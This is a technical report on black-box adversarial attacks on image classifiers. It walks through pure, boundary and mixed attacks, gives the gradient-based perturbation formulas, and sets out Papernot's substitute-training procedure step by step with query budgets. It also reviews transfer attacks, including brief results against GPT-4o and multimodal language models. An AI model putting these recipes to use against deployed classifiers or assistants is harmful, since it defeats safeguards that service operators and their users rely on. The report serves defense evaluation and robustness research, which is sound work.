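# Boundary, Pure and Mixed Black-Box Attacks on Image Classifiers, and Which Defenses Resist Which

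## What a black-box attacker knows and can ask

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Developers set a network's parameters, often millions of numbers, by training it on images with known labels. Given an image x, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for every class, with the scores adding up to 1, and predicts the class with the highest score. A service that runs the classifier may give its users all the scores or only the name of the predicted class, which is called a hard label.

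An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labeled correctly, deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies the altered one as a yield sign.

Black-box attackers make adversarial examples without seeing the classifier's parameters. They work from the classifier's training images, its answers, or both. A defense that stops an attacker who relies on answers may do almost nothing against one who relies on training images. The *target* of an attack is the classifier together with any defense around it.

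"Slightly" needs a number. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the usual rule is that no pixel value may move by more than a perturbation budget ε:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, taken over all pixel values i.

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), an ε of 0.05 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Some attacks limit a different distance, such as the Euclidean length of the whole change. Both limits are rough proxies for what people care about, which is whether a human would still recognize the picture.

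An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not every untargeted success hits the chosen label.

### White-box tests and the masked gradient

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can use them to compute the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's error grows as that pixel brightens. Shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error is often enough to produce an adversarial example, and many white-box attacks refine that step.

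In principle, a white-box attacker is at least as strong as a black-box attacker, because anyone with the model's parameters can run the classifier themselves, get as many labels and scores as they like, and carry out any attack that needs only those outputs. A defense that holds against white-box attackers should therefore also hold against black-box attackers, and cryptographers routinely reason this way. In machine learning this inference often fails, because the usual white-box tests use the gradient and leave out the other attacks a white-box attacker could run.

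Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and an attacker who follows it makes no progress. Adversarial examples may still lie about as close as before, and an attacker who tries slightly larger changes can find them. This is gradient masking, in which a defense spoils the gradient without making the classifier's decisions more stable. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, name non-differentiable components and saturated activations as simple ways to cause it. They also say that masking harms research by making it hard to tell a robust model from a weak attack. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, discuss a later case, k-Winner-Take-All, which builds discontinuous jumps into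 the network itself.

Black-box attacks get around gradient masking because they don't use the target's gradient. Better white-box attacks can get around it too. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes one that replaces the broken gradient with an approximation and that bypassed several masking defenses. Black-box tests therefore don't replace careful white-box tests, but they catch a failure that a careless white-box test would miss, without needing a new attack tailored to every defense.

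### Three attackers

Without the parameters, an attacker may still have training data, hard labels or scores. Mahmood and colleagues sort attacks by which of these they require:

| Attacker | Training data | Hard labels | Scores | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Score-based | – | yes | yes | – |
| Boundary | – | yes | – | – |
| Mixed | yes | yes | – | – |
| Pure | yes | – | – | – |

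A dash means the attacker does not need that item. Every attacker needs at least one image to alter, so "training data" here means enough images to train a classifier.

*Besting the Black-Box*, by Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, covers the attacks in the last three rows. It compares 11 defenses under 14 black-box attacks. This report calls it the "barrier-zone study", after the defense it proposes.

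The **pure attacker** has the original training images and their original labels, but never queries the target. They train their own classifier, the substitute model, use white-box methods to make adversarial examples on it, and then attack the target with those examples. Adversarial examples often fool models they were not made for, a tendency called transfer.

The **boundary attacker** can submit images and see only the hard labels the classifier returns. The attacker uses these labels to search for the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes. The search must start from an image the classifier already mislabels, which need not resemble the original. Brendel and colleagues start from random noise.

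The **mixed attacker** has the training images and can also get hard labels from the target. In the published attack, the attacker replaces the original labels with the target's, adds new images that the target also labels, and trains the substitute on the full set. The substitute then imitates the target, including its defense, while the pure attacker's substitute learns only what an ordinary classifier would learn from the same data.

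The pure and boundary attackers cannot be ranked by strength. The pure attacker has only data and the boundary attacker has only the classifier's answers, so neither can do everything the other can. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, Mahmood and colleagues report that the best boundary attack fooled an undefended classifier on every image, while the best pure attack fooled it on 61.6%. Against a defense from Xie and colleagues that randomly transforms each incoming image, the pure attack did better, succeeding on 64.8% of images compared with 16% for the boundary attack.

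The mixed attacker has both resources and ranks above the other two attackers, but this does not mean that the algorithm of the same name ranks above the other two algorithms.

### What an attacker has and what an attacker does

A threat model specifies what the attacker has, what they want, and how far they may alter the image. An attack algorithm is one way of using what the attacker has. The words "pure", "boundary" and "mixed" refer to both threat models and attack algorithms, which causes confusion.

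A mixed attacker has everything a pure attacker has, so it could run the pure attack. It could also run the boundary attack, which needs only the hard labels. The published mixed algorithm does neither. It uses labels to train a substitute, makes examples on the substitute, and stops. It fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on 74.1% of images, whereas the boundary attack would have fooled it on all of them. Mul-Def is a defense that picks one of several networks at random for each answer. The version with four networks was fooled by the pure attack on 64.0% of images and by the mixed attack on 62.7%. The mixed algorithm did slightly worse here, even though a mixed attacker can always match a pure attacker by ignoring the extra resources.

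A column headed "mixed" in a table of results shows how a defense did against one algorithm. Estimating how it would do against the mixed *attacker* requires taking its worst result over all three kinds of attack. Even that is only an upper limit on the defense's strength, because someone may find a better way to use the same resources. One candidate is to start a boundary search from an example that a substitute model has already brought close.

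The capability table also leaves out the number of queries. A tick under "hard labels" could mean ten queries or ten million. The number matters for attacks on commercial services because, as *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) points out, each query usually costs money. A boundary attacker starts a new search for every image, while a mixed attacker uses queries to build one substitute and can then attack any number of images with it.

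### Where the names come from

The line begins with Papernot and colleagues, whose attacker is poorer than any mixed attacker. This attacker sees hard labels only, knows nothing of the network's structure, and has no large set of training images. The attack on a handwritten-digit classifier starts from 150 test images that the target never trained on, or even from 100 digits that the researchers drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. The attacker generates all further images and lets the target label them. (NIST describes the substitute training in this line of work as relying on score queries, but the 2016 paper is explicit that labels are the only thing its attacker sees.)

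Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information they use, into gradient-based, score-based, transfer-based and decision-based. They call Papernot's method a variant of the transfer attack, but also the most relevant earlier work on decision-based attacks. It fits both categories, which is a good reason for a separate name for attackers who combine a substitute model with queries.

In *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) reserve "pure" for attacks that use only training data, call Papernot's version "oracle-based", and introduce the "mixed" attack, in which the attacker gets the entire training set and unlimited queries. They also describe boundary attacks but do not run them, because they say these attacks need so many queries that they perform worse than pure ones.

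The group changed its terms in 2020. *Beware the Black-Box* mostly calls the mixed attack "adaptive", although its capability table still uses "mixed". This is confusing because the 2019 paper had used "adaptive" for every attack that queries the target. The 2020 paper again omits boundary attacks, this time because even a little randomness in the defense can defeat them. That is a reason to run substitute attacks on randomized defenses, but a poor reason to omit boundary attacks on defenses that use no randomness.

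The barrier-zone study tests boundary attacks, which the two earlier papers did not. Its own defense gives no answer for images that fall in regions between classes, called barrier zones (formerly buffer zones). The version with two networks withstood the best pure attack on 69.9% of CIFAR-10 images and the best boundary attack on none.

The names "boundary", "pure" and "mixed" have not become standard. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) divides black-box attacks into transfer-based, score-based and decision-based, which puts pure and mixed attacks in one class. "Decision-based" is the more common term for boundary attacks. Papers also call the substitute model a surrogate or synthetic model.

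### The missing row: scores

The barrier-zone study tests no score-based attacks, and Mahmood and colleagues give two reasons. First, a form of masking can neutralize these attacks, so a defense may look secure against them when it isn't. Brendel and colleagues explain that score-based attacks estimate the gradient by comparing scores for slightly different images, and that random elements in the network, or a flat plateau of scores around each image, ruin the estimate. Second, services that return only a label are the more realistic case.

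The masking argument is sound in that a score-based attack's failure proves little, but a success would still count against the defense.

The argument from realism is weaker. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that most real prediction services return scores for at least the few most likely classes, and the 2026 paper on stateful detection counts both score-based and decision-based attacks as the most realistic settings. An attacker who receives scores can discard them and run a boundary attack, so a defense that fails against hard labels also fails against scores. But a defense that resists label-only attacks may still fail against scores, so the study's good results hold only for a target that returns labels alone.

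### The attackers on a finer map

Suya and colleagues classify black-box attacks by four features of the threat model: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals (hard label, top few scores, or all scores), how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. The attackers from the capability table are classified below, with Papernot's attacker for comparison.

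| Attacker | Queries | Answer | Match of data | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | no | – | complete | sufficient |
| Boundary | yes | hard label | none needed | none needed |
| Papernot's | yes | hard label | complete | insufficient |
| Mixed | yes | hard label | complete | sufficient |

The table groups Papernot's attack as the survey does, with attacks that train a substitute model on synthetic data. The digits drawn on a trackpad suggest that the attacker's data can resemble the target's training data less closely than this category implies.

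The pure and mixed threat models are generous to the attacker, who has the target's actual training set in both. Suya and colleagues think attackers most commonly have plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, and they found no attack in the literature designed for that situation. Mahmood and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a designer should prepare for the strongest attacker who sees only hard labels. That is right for testing a defense but pessimistic as a forecast of what a stranger could do to a commercial service, so the 2020 paper also tries attackers who hold 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of the training images.

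Some definitions of "black-box" would exclude both of these attackers. NIST defines a black-box attacker as having no prior knowledge of the training data, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, uses "grey-box" for an attacker with access to similar training data. By contrast, the black-box attacker in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is close to the pure attacker: it has full access to one or more surrogate models and sends the target no queries while making the examples. It helps to check which attacker each paper assumed before comparing "black-box robustness" numbers across papers.

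### How the barrier-zone study measures defenses

Mahmood and colleagues test on two sets of small images, each with ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of things like frogs and trucks, in color and 32 pixels square. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing, in grayscale and 28 pixels square. Wherever possible, they build every defense for a dataset on the same network, ResNet56 for CIFAR-10 and VGG16 for Fashion-MNIST. They set ε to 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

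The 14 attacks consist of twelve substitute attacks and two boundary attacks. The pure and the mixed attack each use six white-box methods to make examples on the substitute: FGSM, which takes a single gradient step; BIM, MIM and PGD, which take several; and C&W and EAD, which solve an optimization problem. The boundary attacks are HopSkipJump and RayS, the latter with 10,000 queries per image. The substitute attacks start from the first 1,000 test images that the defense classifies correctly and try to make it misclassify each one.

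Of the fourteen attacks, only the two boundary attacks and the four gradient-step methods, all untargeted, separate good defenses from bad. In the untargeted tests, neither C&W nor EAD is the strongest attack on any defense. In the mixed attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, each fools the target on fewer than 2% of images. Targeted examples also transfer badly. The best targeted pure attack on that network succeeds on 14.7% of images, compared with 61.6% for the best untargeted one.

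Two of the 11 defenses, Barrage of Random Transforms and The Odds are Odd, were not tested against the boundary attacks. Each query in those attacks depends on the answer to the previous one, and the runs would have taken weeks on the authors' machines. Using common networks makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that some defenses were tested in a form their inventors never published. The authors also include their own defense in the comparison.

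The study reports two main quantities, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the target classifies correctly, which is 92.8% for the undefended ResNet56 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of those correctly classified images on which the attack fails. If a target classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 300 of the 900, robust accuracy is 600/900, or 66.7%. Dividing by all 1,000 images would give 60%, so figures from papers that count differently are not directly comparable.

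Some defenses can also return a null label, written ⊥, to flag an image as suspicious instead of classifying it. The study counts a null label on an altered image as a failure of the attack. A target that returned ⊥ for every altered image would therefore have a robust accuracy of 100%, and would lose accuracy only on the ordinary images it also rejected. For example, if the undefended CIFAR-10 network returns ⊥ whenever its top score is below 0.99, its robust accuracy against the mixed attack rises from 25.9% to 89.2%, but its clean accuracy falls from 92.8% to 78.8%.

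## The pure attack

A pure attacker does all the work offline and submits each example to the target once, without knowing which ones will succeed. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants a file to get past a victim's classifier but cannot test it first.

In the barrier-zone study, the substitute is a shallow network with four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers. Mahmood and colleagues train it for 100 passes through the data. The training does not depend on the target, so the same substitute can be used against every defense.

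### Six ways to make an example

Let L(x, y) be the substitute's loss on image x with correct label y. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the score for y, so the loss grows as the substitute becomes less sure of the right answer. The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

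x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

For example, three pixels might have values 0.40, 0.98 and 0.10, with gradient entries 0.012, 0.003 and −0.008. At ε = 0.05, the values become 0.45, 1.00 and 0.05. The second would have reached 1.03, but the maximum brightness is 1. The first and third values both change by 0.05, although the first has a larger gradient.

These small changes matter because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the gradient entries have an average size of 0.01, changing each value by 0.05 would raise the loss by about 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1.5, on a straight-line estimate. That would cut the score of the correct class from 0.90 to about 0.19. The estimate is rough because the real loss surface curves, which is why the attack takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

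The iterated version (BIM, also called I-FGSM) does this with a step size α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here "clip" moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps brightness between 0 and 1. Mahmood and colleagues take ten steps of size 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

The momentum version (MIM, or MI-FGSM) steps along a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one:

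gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all entries, puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. In the barrier-zone study μ is 1, so old gradients keep their full weight. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.400 and its scaled gradient is +0.0004 at the first step and −0.0001 at the second. The iterated method moves the pixel to 0.405 and then back to 0.400. With momentum, the sum after two steps is still positive (+0.0003), so the pixel moves from 0.405 to 0.410.

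Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterated method started from a random point near the original image.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) doesn't spend a fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that fools the substitute, by minimizing

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(s_y − s_wrong, −κ)

where s_y is the score of the correct class and s_wrong the highest score of any other class. The first term keeps the change small. The second rewards a wrong answer, but only until the wrong class leads by a margin κ. A search over c sets the balance between the two. The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds a multiple of ‖x′ − x‖₁, which favors changes concentrated in few pixels.

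These are the robust accuracies, in percent, of the two undefended networks under the untargeted pure attack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.3 | 42.9 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 36.3 |
| MIM | 38.4 | 35.1 |
| PGD | 45.5 | 37.4 |
| C&W | 92.3 | 91.4 |
| EAD | 91.9 | 90.5 |

C&W and EAD do badly because they minimize the change needed to fool the substitute. Suppose that, in some direction from the original image, the substitute's decision boundary is 0.8 units away and the target's is 1.1. An attack that makes the smallest sufficient change stops just past 0.8, where the target still classifies the image correctly. An attack that uses its full budget of 1.5 fools both. A larger κ would push C&W's images deeper into the wrong class, but the study's list of attack settings gives no value for it. The study also ran C&W with a Euclidean distance, because that was the only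 version fast enough for its hardware. The 92% therefore shows that minimal changes transfer badly, but it is weak evidence about optimization attacks in general.

The table has a second oddity. On CIFAR-10, ten gradient steps do no better than one.

### Why examples transfer

It isn't obvious that an example made on one network should fool another. The proposed explanations answer slightly different questions, and more than one may be right.

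The simplest explanation for transfer is that networks trained on the same task end up with similar decision boundaries, so a direction that leads out of the correct class in one network also does so in another. If so, transfer should be strongest between near-identical networks. Mahmood and colleagues (2019) cite a success rate of nearly 100% between networks with the same architecture and training data on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

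Transfer should also fall as architectures diverge. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 1,000 ImageNet-style images at ε = 16/255 (about 0.063), and tried them on seven other undefended networks. Three were convolutional and four were transformer-based, meaning they relate patches of the image to one another through attention. Momentum examples fooled the convolutional networks on 37% to 58% of images, but the transformer-based ones on only 15% to 28%.

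But similarity can't be the only factor, because some targets are easier to fool whatever the substitute. In the same benchmark, examples made on a transformer with an attack designed for transformers fool the convolutional VGG-16 on 80.3% of images but PiT, another transformer, on only 61.3%.

A second hypothesis, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that images contain patterns that predict the label but mean little to a person. Every network trained on such images would learn to use these patterns, so an adversarial change that alters them could fool many networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues found some indirect evidence of shared features in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), where they attacked up to 64 substitutes at once. As they added models, the perturbations transferred better and began to look like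 the target class. But the hypothesis concerns features that people can't recognize, and results from a 64-model attack explain little about why the noise-like perturbations from a single small network transfer.

The third explanation for why some examples transfer and others don't is that an attack can overfit its substitute. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the iterated method fooled the substitute on 99.6% of images, against 49.2% for a single step. On the seven other undefended networks, it averaged about 20%, against 29% for the single step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) attributes this to perturbations being specialized to the substitute's local gradients.

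More iterations can make the attack less successful against the target. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked an Inception-v3 target through a ResNet-50 substitute, and the iterated method's success rate fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. They attribute the drop to the method keeping only the sign of the gradient, which makes it take full-sized steps even when the gradient is nearly zero, so it overshoots and oscillates. That may well contribute, but it can't be the full explanation, because the attack fooled its own substitute 99.6% of the time, which it would not have done if it had merely oscillated.

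If overfitting is the problem, the remedy is to look for "flat" examples, where the loss stays high for all nearby images. The target's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the substitute's, so a flat example still has a high loss on the target. The best gradient-based attack in the benchmark searches for such examples and averages 87% on the seven other undefended networks, compared with 34% for plain momentum. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a similar advantage for an attack that optimizes flatness on pairs of substitutes. This explanation assumes that the two networks are broadly alike, so it supplements the first one.

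Preprocessing by the target can also weaken transfer. Some defenses in the benchmark clean an image before classifying it. Momentum examples succeeded on 17.9% of images against HGD, a trained denoiser, and 13.3% against DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. But cleaning doesn't always help, since the same examples succeeded on 58.5% against NRP, which also cleans images.

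Attacks can transfer between models trained on different data, although the difference should also weaken transfer. Liu and colleagues used 12 public models trained on image-caption pairs to attack commercial systems whose training data they did not have. At ε = 16/255, GPT-4o described the attacker's chosen object in 99% of images when the object was a cat and 52% when it was a car. Halving ε to 8/255 cut those figures to 58% and 22%.

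### The strongest transfer attacks

Most of the progress since the momentum method has come from two ideas, and both are ways to avoid overfitting.

One is to transform the image at random while computing the gradient. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes the general form as a search for the perturbation δ that maximizes

E_T [ L(T(x + δ), y) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

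where T is a random transformation such as resizing, shifting or rotating blocks of the image, and E_T is the average over such transformations. A perturbation that survives them all is unlikely to depend on one network's quirks. The strongest attack of this kind in the 2026 benchmark is OPS, from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. It combines random transformations with random perturbations of the current example. From the single ResNet-50 it fooled the seven other undefended networks on 96% of images on average, where plain momentum managed 34%.

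The comparison somewhat favors OPS. The benchmark's standard setting gives attacks ten iterations, but one iteration of OPS gathers gradients from many altered copies of the image and so takes much more computation than one momentum step. Suya and colleagues object in general to comparing attacks at equal iteration counts, because an attacker cares about running time.

The other idea is to attack several substitutes at once by averaging their losses, scores or gradients. The benchmark's four transformer-based networks are a clean test because none of them served as a substitute in the attacks below. MBA is an ensemble attack that samples many variants of its substitutes, and MEF is the plateau-seeking attack described above. The figures are average success rates computed from Wang and colleagues' results.

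| Attack | Substitutes | Success on four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | ResNet-50 | 23% |
| Momentum | four convolutional networks | 54% |
| MBA | four convolutional networks | 71% |
| MEF | ResNet-50 | 82% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 95% |

The momentum method's success rate more than doubles when it uses four substitutes instead of one. Using a better attack on a single substitute raises success even more, and attackers can combine the two approaches. Designers now also mix architectures. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), for example, uses two transformers and two convolutional networks as substitutes.

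How far does adding models go? Liu and colleagues drew ensembles of 1 to 64 from a pool of public classifiers and ran targeted attacks on seven other classifiers, using 100 images, five target classes and ε = 8/255. Success followed

success rate = a · log T + C

where T is the number of substitutes. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points, until the rate nears 100%. The total gain on undefended classifiers was more than 30%. Untargeted attacks follow the same pattern, but Liu and colleagues had to shrink ε to 2/255 to see it, because at larger budgets the attack soon succeeded on every image.

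According to the paper's theory, if the substitutes are independent draws from the population of possible classifiers, the example that is best for the ensemble approaches the one that is best for the whole population, and the gap in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The paper acknowledges that its public ImageNet classifiers do not strictly meet this assumption, so only the measurements support the logarithmic law.

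The gain depends on how the attack combines the models. Liu and colleagues found that with many substitutes the gradients point in conflicting directions and largely cancel, so the plain momentum method improves more slowly. They used CWA, an optimizer that favors directions common to the models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, however, CWA does worse on the four transformers than simple averaging, at about 40% against 54%. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple averaging is inferior to methods that reweight or regularize the gradients, but their results hardly support this. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two papers is that four models don't conflict enough for CWA to help, though one paper also uses targeted attacks and the other untargeted ones.

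Using more substitutes still helps in the newest work. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attacks multimodal language models, which give written answers to questions about images. Its attack succeeds 81.4% of the time with three substitutes and 60.0% with one. An earlier method with three substitutes reached 46.2%.

### What this means for the barrier-zone figures

By these standards, the pure attack in the barrier-zone study is weak. It uses one substitute with seven layers of weights against a 56-layer target, and its best method, momentum, dates from 2018. Under the same threat model, an attacker who holds the full training set could train a ResNet56, or twenty different networks, and run a plateau-seeking or transformation-based attack on all of them. Mahmood and colleagues say that a better substitute architecture and a stronger method than momentum might raise the success rate.

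How much newer attacks would raise the pure attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 is unknown, because they were measured on larger images and at a slightly larger ε. Wang and colleagues' success rate also counts every wrong label, including those on images the target would have misclassified anyway. But the undefended CIFAR-10 network still resisted the pure attack on 38.4% of images, and a modern attack would probably make that figure much lower, so the study's pure-attack results are best read as upper limits on robust accuracy.

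The study's summary makes the defenses look even stronger against the pure attack. Its scores match the detailed results only if one leaves out the momentum method, which is the strongest of the six methods against most of the defenses. For the eight-network version of the study's own defense, the text reports a robust accuracy of 92.8% on CIFAR-10, but the detailed results give 89.2%.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a weak attack may overstate some defenses more than others, by enough to change their ranking. Under the momentum attack, 13.3% of examples succeed against DiffPure and 40.6% against an adversarially trained network, so DiffPure looks far safer. Under OPS the order reverses, with 88.9% succeeding against DiffPure and 60.9% against the adversarially trained network.

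## The mixed attack

A mixed attacker has to train a new substitute model for each target, because the target labels the training data. The method grew out of Papernot's attack, which needs very little data.

### Papernot's substitute attack

An attacker who had the target's label for every possible image would have a copy of the target. But even a 28 × 28 grayscale digit with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms. Papernot and colleagues tried querying with random noise instead, but substitutes trained on the answers failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't resemble digits. Their attack starts from a few real images and uses the substitute to choose more:

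1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. Get the target's label for every image in the set.
4. Train the substitute on the labeled set.
5. Make a slightly altered copy of every image, add the copies to the set, and return to step 3.

After a few rounds, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the substitute with a white-box method such as FGSM.

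Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on images they uploaded but did not reveal its architecture or parameters. Six rounds of doubling from 100 hand-drawn digits required 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 labels. The substitute classified only 67.0% of standard test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. Yet the target misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute, and 84.2% when the attack started from 150 real test digits. These rates include the roughly 5% of digits that the target would have misclassified without an attack. The perturbation budget was also large (ε = 0.3).

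In Papernot and colleagues' results, a substitute's accuracy seems strongly linked to how well its examples transfer, and its architecture seems to matter too. They attacked another digit classifier through nine substitute architectures, and transfer ranged from 43.5% to 75.7%. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and the correlation between accuracy and transfer across the nine was about 0.88. Yet they conclude that accuracy has no strong link to transfer and that architecture matters little. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), which covers ways to copy a model through its answers, treats the choice of architecture as fundamental.

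Doubling the number of images each round soon requires many labels, so Papernot and colleagues also offer a version that needs fewer. After the first σ rounds, the attacker alters only κ randomly chosen images per round. Starting from n images, ρ rounds then need n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ) labels instead of n · 2^ρ. With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, that is 2,000 labels instead of 6,400.

### The Jacobian step

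The altered copies in step 5 come from the substitute's Jacobian. This is a table with a row for each class and a column for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the class's score rises as that pixel brightens. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The attacker uses only the row for the label c that the target gave the image, and keeps only the signs:

x_new = x + λ · sign(J_c(x))

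Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.40, 0.70 and 0.20, and the substitute's Jacobian is:

| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Dog | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Truck | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Each column sums to zero because the scores always add up to 1. If the target labels the image "cat", the signs are +, − and +. With λ = 0.1, the new image has values 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30. If the target had labeled the image "dog", the new values would have been 0.30, 0.80 and 0.10.

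The step raises the substitute's cat score by about 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.12. If the target labels the new image a dog, the attacker has found a confident mistake in the substitute, and retraining can correct it. If the target also labels it a cat, the attacker learns less. A step in the opposite direction would lower the cat score and move the image toward the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute imitated the target better when λ changed sign every few rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past their brightness limits. Exploring both directions may also help in itself.

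### The mixed algorithm, line by line

Mahmood and colleagues start from the entire training set instead of a few images. On CIFAR-10 their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Submit all 50,000 training images to the target and record its labels, ignoring the original ones.
2. Train the substitute on these images and labels, starting from random parameters.
3. Shift every image by λ = 0.1 times the signs from the Jacobian.
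4. Submit the shifted images to the target, and add them to the training set with the labels it returns.
5. Train the substitute on the larger set, continuing from its current parameters.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the chosen number of rounds.
7. Take clean test images and make adversarial examples from them on the final substitute.

(The study's appendix defines the Jacobian with respect to the substitute's parameters. This must be a slip, because it would give one rate per parameter instead of one per pixel.)

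The attacker already has labels for the images in step 1, and an undefended network would probably return nearly the same ones. A defense that changes the network's decisions will return some different labels, and the substitute needs to learn those differences.

The attacker in *Beware the Black-Box* discards any image for which the target returns a null label. Training the substitute on these images as an extra "suspicious" class might lead the attacker to examples that the target would refuse to classify. Discarding them avoids this but leaves less training data. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could make good use of the discarded images.

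Against the undefended networks, the mixed attack clearly beats the pure one. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, success with the momentum method rises from 64.9% to 88.9%. The target's answers may not account for all of the gain, because the mixed substitute also trains on several times as many images and for longer. A pure attacker could make the same shifted images and give each one the label of the original, without querying the target. Comparing the mixed attack with that version would show how much the target's labels contribute.

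### The query bill

The barrier-zone study gives two different accounts of how many labels the attack needs. Its pseudo-code shifts only the newest batch of images, so each round adds 50,000. In its appendix, every image in the set gets a shifted copy, so each round doubles the set. The number of rounds is set to 4, but the study is unclear about whether this includes the first round of training, before any images are added. The pseudo-code in *Beware the Black-Box* does include it, so only three rounds add images.

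| How the set grows | Labels after three enlargements | Labels after four enlargements |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images added each time | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Set doubles each time | 400,000 | 800,000 |

The attacker makes these queries only once, whereas the RayS boundary attack may use up to 10,000 on every image. With four enlargements, the mixed attack needs 250,000 queries if each round adds 50,000, or 800,000 if the set doubles each round. RayS could use that many on 25 or 80 images, respectively, and could need 10 million for the 1,000 test images that the study uses for substitute attacks.

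This comparison does not account for failed attacks. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, RayS succeeded on 98% of images and the mixed attack on 74.1%. Counting queries per successful example raises the break-even points to about 33 and 106 images. If the boundary attack needed only 1,000 queries per image, the mixed attack would have to cover 250 or 800 images before it needed fewer queries overall, even ignoring its failures. The mixed attack therefore suits someone who wants to fool a classifier many times and can accept some misses, while a boundary search is better for an attacker with one particular image in mind.

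### How much training data the attacker needs

Mahmood and colleagues measured how the attack depends on data by giving the attacker different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set. Using FGSM against the undefended network, success rose from 24.7% with 0.3% of the images, close to Papernot's setting, to 66.6% with all of them. (The study's main text reports a gain of 49.4 percentage points, but 7.5 of those come from switching from FGSM to the momentum method.) The full results from Mahmood and colleagues in *Beware the Black-Box* fill in the range between:

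| Share of training images | Success with FGSM | Success with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.9% | 20.7% |
| 25% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| 50% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
| 75% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| 100% | 66.6% | 74.1% |
| 100%, no queries (pure attack) | 55.7% | 61.6% |

With the momentum method, an attacker with three quarters of the data and access to the target does about as well as one with all the data and no access. Each figure was measured on only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

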